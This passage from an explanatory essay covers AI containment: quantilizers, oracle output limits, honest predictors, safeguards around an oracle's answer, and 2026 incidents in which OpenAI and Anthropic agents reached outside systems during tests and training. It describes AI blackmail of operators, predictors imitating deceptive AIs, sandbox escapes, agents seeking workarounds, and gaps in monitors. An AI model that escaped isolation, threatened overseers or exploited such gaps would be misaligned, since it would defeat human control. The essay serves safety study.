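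The theorem doesn't give a date by which the AI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it had learned enough about the outside world to plan anything there. This is plausible for an AI that starts out ignorant, but much less convincing for one that has already learned a great deal about the world from internet text, as current language models have.

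Even a perfectly myopic AI has a reason to give convincing answers, and being correct helps it only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people could fix it by trial and error. The operator might ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next. Trial and error seems reasonable where people can survive a few mistakes, but an operator who followed a convincing, wrong plan for handling a deadly virus might not get a second attempt. Still, the AI would have no reason to prefer a fatal plan to an equally convincing harmless one, so the risk would be closer to that of an ordinary error than to that of a hostile choice.

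They take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause a disaster outside the room unless the operator gives it full reward, and it would have no reason to call the disaster off afterwards. They answer that the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. The operator would need unusual discipline, since they would also have to avoid telling anybody what the AI wrote.

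### Choosing at random from the better options

The counterfactual oracle and the sealed room work only if the AI pursues the reward that people designed. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer to limit the damage when the goal itself is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal and gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, an AI that maximises profit will carry out that plan.

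A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a list of ordinary actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a human trader is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected benefit, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one of those at random. With *q* = 0.01 and 10,000 equally likely trading plans, it keeps the best 100.

Each of those 100 plans had a probability of 1 in 10,000 before the selection and has 1 in 100 after it. No plan has become more than 100 times as likely, so the expected harm can't have grown by more than that either:

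expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from an ordinary choice

This is true however badly people specified the goal, as long as harm is never negative. If ordinary trading causes a crash one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every plan that causes a crash is among the most profitable 1%.

The baseline bound also gives a limit of 100 times the ordinary harm when an AI chooses freely among 100 answers, or about 6.6 bits. The trading plans can be hundreds of pages long. A quantilizer thus works like an output limit that measures how far the AI departs from ordinary behaviour, regardless of the length of its text.

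Operators can use the same idea with an AI that they don't trust to choose at random. Suppose people write 100 plans, the AI nominates ten, and people roll a ten-sided die to pick one of those. If one of the 100 plans is fatal, a lottery among all of them would pick it 1% of the time. A hostile AI can raise that to 10% by nominating the fatal plan, but could raise it to 100% if it made the final choice itself.

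How much quality a quantilizer loses depends on how rare the best actions are. If plans vary evenly in value from 0 to 100, a random plan from the top 1% is worth 99.5 on average, almost as good as the best. But if one plan in a million cures a disease and the others achieve nothing, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds the cure only once in 10,000 attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes the same difficulty with a system that acts like a randomly chosen good person, which is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

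Operators can get better results from a quantilizer by lowering *q*, but each reduction relaxes the limit on harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an analysis of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, warns that people could keep accepting a little more risk for better results until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Lowering *q* also takes more computing. A simple way to build a quantilizer is to draw many actions from the base distribution and keep the best. A hundred draws give about 6.6 bits of selection, but 20 bits take a million draws. The forum post expresses doubt that this could compete with training a larger model.

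According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely in each decision, so three separate decisions can make a combination of actions up to a million times as likely. A rare combination of three ordinary actions could then become almost certain. If the quantilizer instead selects a complete three-step plan from the top 1% of such plans, the limit stays at a factor of 100, but the later steps can respond only to events that the plan covers.

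MIRI mentions a second weakness, which arises when ordinary actions have very large effects. If people's everyday choices do enormous good and enormous harm in roughly equal measure, the two may cancel out, so ordinary behaviour looks safe. But the quantilizer's guarantee only limits the harm to 100 times that enormous amount, and doesn't ensure that the good increases to match.

### Where ordinary behaviour comes from

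All of this requires a base distribution that people can trust. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks an apple at random will almost certainly get a good one, without inspecting any. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from, and nobody has a complete answer.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would do the task. The model might instead describe the plans of someone who only believes they are a good person. One commenter thinks this kind of unsafe base distribution matters more than the tradeoff between safety and quality. That seems right, because 1/*q* multiplies whatever danger the base distribution contains.

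Ordinary behaviour can also become more dangerous over time. A quantilizer might achieve its goal by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI's summary suggests that it would avoid this if such a step were bizarre by the standards of the base distribution. The step would have been bizarre for a person in 2015, but it is less so now that many people routinely hand their work to AI agents. A base distribution drawn from recent behaviour would therefore offer less protection against it.

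*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, another forum post, applies a similar idea to language models. The design blends a powerful, untrusted model's probabilities for each next piece of text with those of a weaker model that people consider harmless. It limits how far the blend can depart from the weaker model, as measured by *KL-divergence*, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. When a doctor asks which of two drugs to give, the powerful model needs to contribute only one bit, and the weaker model can spread that bit over a normal, readable reply.

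This protects much less than a quantilizer with a similar budget, because KL-divergence is an average. If the harmless model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing something catastrophic, a one-bit budget lets the blend raise that chance to about 3%. A quantilizer that keeps the better half of the options could at most double it. The post calls its bounds on catastrophe very weak.

A commenter there proposes letting the powerful model choose freely among the replies that make up the most likely 98% of the harmless model's output. Those replies can include a deadly one even if the harmless model gives deadly replies no more than 1% of the time, though the commenter believes they can't. Suppose the harmless model gives one particular deadly reply 1% of the time and divides the other 99% equally among 9,900 harmless replies. Each harmless reply then has a chance of only 0.01%, so the deadly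 one is the most likely reply and the powerful model can choose it.

### Predictors built to have no aims

Developers could try to build an AI that has no aims, instead of managing the aims it has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system is meant to explain the world without trying to change it, to help with research, and to check the actions that other AIs propose.

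The Scientist AI would weigh competing theories instead of settling on one. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug is poisonous, the system should report a substantial chance of poisoning. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues borrow an idea close to the counterfactual oracle. People can ask the system what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has only one best solution, the correct probabilities. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

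The main advance of 2026 is a mathematical safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument starts with how developers would convert the training data. Most human writing reports what somebody claimed, so they would record a sentence such as "the bridge is safe" as "this engineer wrote that the bridge is safe". The Predictor must then estimate separately whether the bridge is safe. The aim is a system that explains why people write what they do, including their lies and their wish to survive, without learning to imitate them. The paper specifies what the converted training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for producing it.

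The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means the developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its forecasts. They may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing how well their published forecasts turned out, because that could favour a version that influences the world. The developers can include what happened after a forecast in a later Predictor's data, but only as a record of past events.

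Bengio and colleagues also address forecasts that change what they predict, such as those about the bank for which 5% and 99% are both honest forecasts. In the new design, the Predictor only works out what would follow each possible announcement, and separate software chooses which one to make, using rules that people can read and audit. For the bank, the rule could simply be that it should survive.

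### Could a predictor acquire aims anyway?

Training might still produce a Predictor with hidden aims, even though nobody rewarded them. The 2026 paper gives a bound on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all the Predictors that random starting settings could produce were grouped by how well they fit the training target, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound on a chosen answer also multiplies a small baseline by the amount of selection.

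Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires a coordinated pattern of errors. In their design, the Predictor also estimates the danger of releasing its own answers, and software withholds any answer whose estimated danger is too high. A Predictor with hidden aims would have to understate the danger consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues also argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects.

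The second claim is harder to accept, because good Predictors are also extremely rare among random ones, and training still finds them. Sorting the Predictors by accuracy partly answers this objection, since it compares dangerous ones only with harmless ones that fit equally well. But planning towards a goal might be one of the easier ways for a network to become accurate, so training could favour systems that plan, even without rewarding harm. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a limit on *C*. The paper also concedes that a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words, which people therefore couldn't audit.

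The argument is weakest for the short answers of a low-bandwidth oracle. It covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a small mistake in one yes-or-no answer may be enough to approve the wrong drug. It also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors. *AI Safety* (September 2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system. When an AI agent proposes a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and the operators would still rely on independent verification and controls.

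### Accurate predictions of a harmful AI

A predictor with no aims can still produce the work of something with aims. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that a language model asked for the work of an extremely capable biologist might imitate a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. The risk grows as people ask for more impressive results.

Suppose a model expects a hostile AI, posing as a scientist, to write 1% of the research papers published in 2035. It also expects one in ten of the hostile AI's papers to contain a breakthrough, compared with one in 10,000 papers by humans. If people ask the model for any paper from 2035, there is a 1% chance that it imitates the hostile AI. If they ask for a paper with a breakthrough, the chance is about 91%, because the hostile AI would write most of those papers. The model could produce such a paper without any aims of its own, just by accurately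 predicting who would write it.

A counterfactual oracle has the same problem. Hiding its answer removes that answer's influence, but the hostile AI would still exist in the world where the answer is hidden. A good forecast of that AI's writing would include whatever it had written to manipulate people.

Scientist AI reduces this danger by separating what is true from what somebody would write. People can ask how likely a compound is to be safe, and a hostile AI's opinion then counts only as evidence. This protection does not apply when they ask for predicted text or code. An honest Predictor would correctly predict the next version of a popular program, including anything a hostile AI had hidden in it.

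## Which safeguards are needed around the answer?

Nobody can yet be sure that a design has removed an AI's power or motive to choose a harmful answer, but people can control what happens after it answers. Suppose the chemists with 1,024 untested compounds ask an oracle which one is most likely to cure a disease. The ten-bit answer has no effect until somebody looks up the compound, makes it and gives it to a patient. People can stop a bad answer at any of these steps, even if they don't know the oracle's motive.

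### From the list to the patient

The chemists write and number the list themselves, keep it on their own computer, and accept only a number from 1 to 1,024 from the oracle. The oracle then can't add anything of its own, such as an unusual recipe for making the compound. Before asking the question, the chemists must also read the list and remove compounds that are dangerous to make or store, such as explosives and close relatives of nerve agents. At an hour per compound, this takes five people about five weeks. The oracle must have no part in writing the list, because if it proposed the 1,024 compounds, it would already have chosen among far more options than ten bits allow.

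People who read the answer won't spot a poison they don't recognise, so no answer should lead by itself to something people can't undo. Here the oracle's number leads only to making one gram of the compound for laboratory tests, and more than one person must separately agree before it is given to people. Suppose a bad drug would harm 10,000 patients if the company sold it at once, but only 20 volunteers if it began with a small trial. If the same is true of every bad answer, the limit on expected harm falls by a factor of 500. Shortening the answer by nine bits would lower the limit by about as much, but would leave the oracle only two compounds to choose from.

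Publishing the answer is also irreversible. If the company announces that an oracle has found a cure, patients may buy the compound elsewhere, and a later correction won't reach them all.

The laboratory's tests should be independent of the oracle. Testers who know which compound a superintelligence recommended may explain away a bad result. The company can guard against this by mixing the oracle's choice with nine compounds picked at random, sending all ten as coded samples, and revealing which is which only after the testers have reported their results.

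*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking an oracle only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and checking a random sample of its answers. People would choose the sample after the oracle had answered, so that it couldn't behave well only when it expected a test. If 1,000 answers chosen this way all prove correct, people can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the oracle's answers are wrong. The sample can therefore show that ordinary errors are uncommon, but it would probably miss a rare betrayal. If one answer in a million is fatal, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one is about one in a thousand, so any answer on which lives depend needs its own check.

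The same paper proposes putting one question to several oracles that can't communicate. If ten compounds would suit a hostile oracle equally well, two hostile oracles that choose independently will name the same one only 10% of the time, and three will do so 1% of the time. A disagreement would warn the chemists that something was wrong. The paper recommends oracles with different designs and motives, since copies of one program might well give the same deceptive answer.

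A delay before people act on the answer leaves time for these checks and for slow harms to appear. If a compound damages the liver after six months, a three-month trial will miss it. But if the disease kills 1,000 people a month and the drug would save them all, 6,000 people will die during six more months of testing. The company should decide how long to wait before it hears the answer, so that it doesn't rush because the result is exciting. Some questions, such as whether a missile is on its way, leave no time for a delay, and that is a good reason not to put them to an untrusted oracle.

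These steps control only the official answer. If the oracle's computer were connected to the laboratory's network, it might start the synthesis equipment or alter the test results without anybody consulting the list. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends keeping the oracle in a cage that blocks radio signals and giving it no control over moving parts. It describes simple barriers as more reliable than clever ones, because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't knock down a wall without limbs. For the drug question, the only output could be a row of ten lamps, which a person reads at a fixed time and copies by hand. Ten lamps that are each either on or off can show only 1,024 patterns, so the hardware limits the size of the answer.

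The paper also supports resetting the oracle after each run, which would disrupt some of its long-term plans. It argues that restricting what the oracle is told would help less, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from the question alone.

An answer can also do harm through a weakness in whatever receives it. Engineers can harden the laboratory by making the receiving computer reject anything but a whole number from 1 to 1,024, fitting the synthesis equipment with a physical stop at one gram, and installing ventilation that contains poisonous vapour. These measures reduce the harm from both random and hostile answers, so they also protect against accidents and human saboteurs.

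How well several safeguards work together depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose ten of the 1,024 compounds are dangerous, and that reading the list misses 20% of dangerous compounds, laboratory tests miss 10%, and the trial misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, each dangerous compound has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three, and a hostile oracle has about a 1% chance of having at least one to choose from. But if all three safeguards miss the same slow-acting poisons, each dangerous compound has a 5% chance of getting through, and the oracle's chance of having at least one rises to 40%. Another short trial would add little protection in that case, but a long-term animal study might catch these poisons.

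### Can a checker recognise every harmful program?

A theorem from computer science seems to show that no checking of this sort can be complete. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people.

Their proof starts from the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no procedure can get this right for every program. Now suppose that somebody has built a perfect harm checker, which reports whether any given program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that does two things:

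1. It runs some other program, *T*, which can't affect the outside world.
2. If *T* stops, it does something that harms people.

This program does harm if and only if *T* stops, so the checker's verdict would show whether *T* stops. Since *T* can be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so a perfect harm checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program whenever it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, and conclude that no program can do this for a superintelligence.

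For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproven conjecture about whole numbers and open a gas valve if it finds one. People would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program will ever do harm.

However, the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and the chemists have only 1,024 compounds. They can examine these one at a time, without a procedure that works for everything. A correct table of verdicts exists for any finite list, and the theorem doesn't prevent people from filling it in. Whether they fill it in correctly depends on how much they know about chemistry and medicine, so they may still miss some poisons.

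A comparison in the paper happens to illustrate the reply. It involves finding which very simple program of a given size writes the most symbols on a tape before it stops. No procedure can solve this problem for every size. In 2016, there were still about 40 programs with only five internal states that researchers believed would never stop but couldn't prove it. By 2024, an online group of volunteers had settled all the five-state cases and had a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve a limited set of cases of a problem that no procedure can solve in general, though these cases took decades.

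Operators can also reject anything they can't verify and accept that they will lose some good items. Containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it must let every harmless program run, but cautious operators don't have to meet that requirement. They would never permit the program with the gas valve, whether or not the conjecture is true.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They object that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require it to take in the state of the whole world. This is a fair objection about usefulness, since a ten-bit answer about one disease falls far short of ending epidemics. But their theorem does not rule out using an AI safely for narrower questions. The theorem is a bigger problem for AI systems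 that write and run programs.

### Containment in practice in 2026

The AI systems that companies struggled to contain in 2026 were *agents*, which work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents at OpenAI reached outside systems during internal tests in July and again during training in September. According to Anthropic, Claude models also reached outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests.

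After the July incident, in which agents entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI described its response in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It began to move model-written code into more isolated sandboxes and to arrange its network so that breaking one barrier would no longer be enough to reach the internet. For its more capable models, it now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the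 monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires.

OpenAI later replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used this incident to improve its monitors. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

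An alert also has to reach somebody who understands it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI has since clarified its rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

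In September OpenAI proposed a further safeguard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. A *safety case* is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because it doubts anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

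Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026). If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also store records of the agents' activity where nobody could alter them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The veto and the automatic pause resemble the drug company's rule that no answer should lead by itself to an irreversible act.

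OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October without access to the live internet, but complete isolation was hard to achieve. After July the company had kept a few outside connections for record-keeping and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had its own agents test these services, they found flaws in almost every one. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened the network restrictions. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

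By November OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about how a model will behave. As a finished model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding software. ITHome reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order.

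Anthropic responded with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), in which it similarly admitted that its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. By default, cybersecurity tests now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and testers must verify this before every test. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, can block an attempt to leave the sandbox before the action runs. It then ends the task and alerts a person.

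Under the new rules, testers must confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for workarounds when a task can't be completed. They must also tell the model what it may and may not access. Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. Its own computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which is stricter than limiting the rate of that traffic.

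Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This supports physical isolation as a safeguard, but it also shows that assuming the isolation works is dangerous. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress had already criticised the company for taking about three months to find an incident from April. Anthropic later tested its new live monitors on this kind of behaviour, and they caught it reliably. However, another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident.

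Both companies also slowed down. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer (Nolan, 2026). It later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to any incidents, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before they built more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The limits would apply to an AI's abilities rather than the size of its output, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

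### Why output limits suit agents poorly

None of these measures is an output limit like the oracle's ten bits, because an agent couldn't work under such a limit. An agent that repairs software has to read files, run commands, look at the results and try again. Suppose it takes 500 actions, each a choice among 1,024 permitted commands. That comes to 5,000 bits, so the bound based on baseline harm gives no protection, and nobody could read every possible sequence of commands in advance. Checking each action for half an hour would take a person more than ten days of uninterrupted work.

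A short list of commands can also be misleading, because one of them might be "run the program you have just written", which covers every program the agent can write. The operators would then be dealing with arbitrary programs again, and the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does apply to those.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence helps a model solve difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

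OpenAI's new training environment restricts where an agent's output can go instead of how long it is. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can use browsers, other computer tools and code without accessing a live website. An agent can send millions of bits inside this world, but none reach anyone else's computer as long as the isolation holds.

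Even this setup is far less isolated than the sealed bunker, because OpenAI's researchers still need access to the machines. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued before the change that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. InfoCom reports that he also doubted whether the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

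For some research, operators could combine a sealed offline environment with an output limit. An agent might spend weeks there simulating the 1,024 compounds with whatever tools it needed, then report its choice with the ten lamps. The chemists would still control everything that happened next. But this works only if people want a small result at the end. An agent that answers a company's email or repairs a live server has to act on outside systems throughout its work, and many of its actions take effect before anyone could check them.
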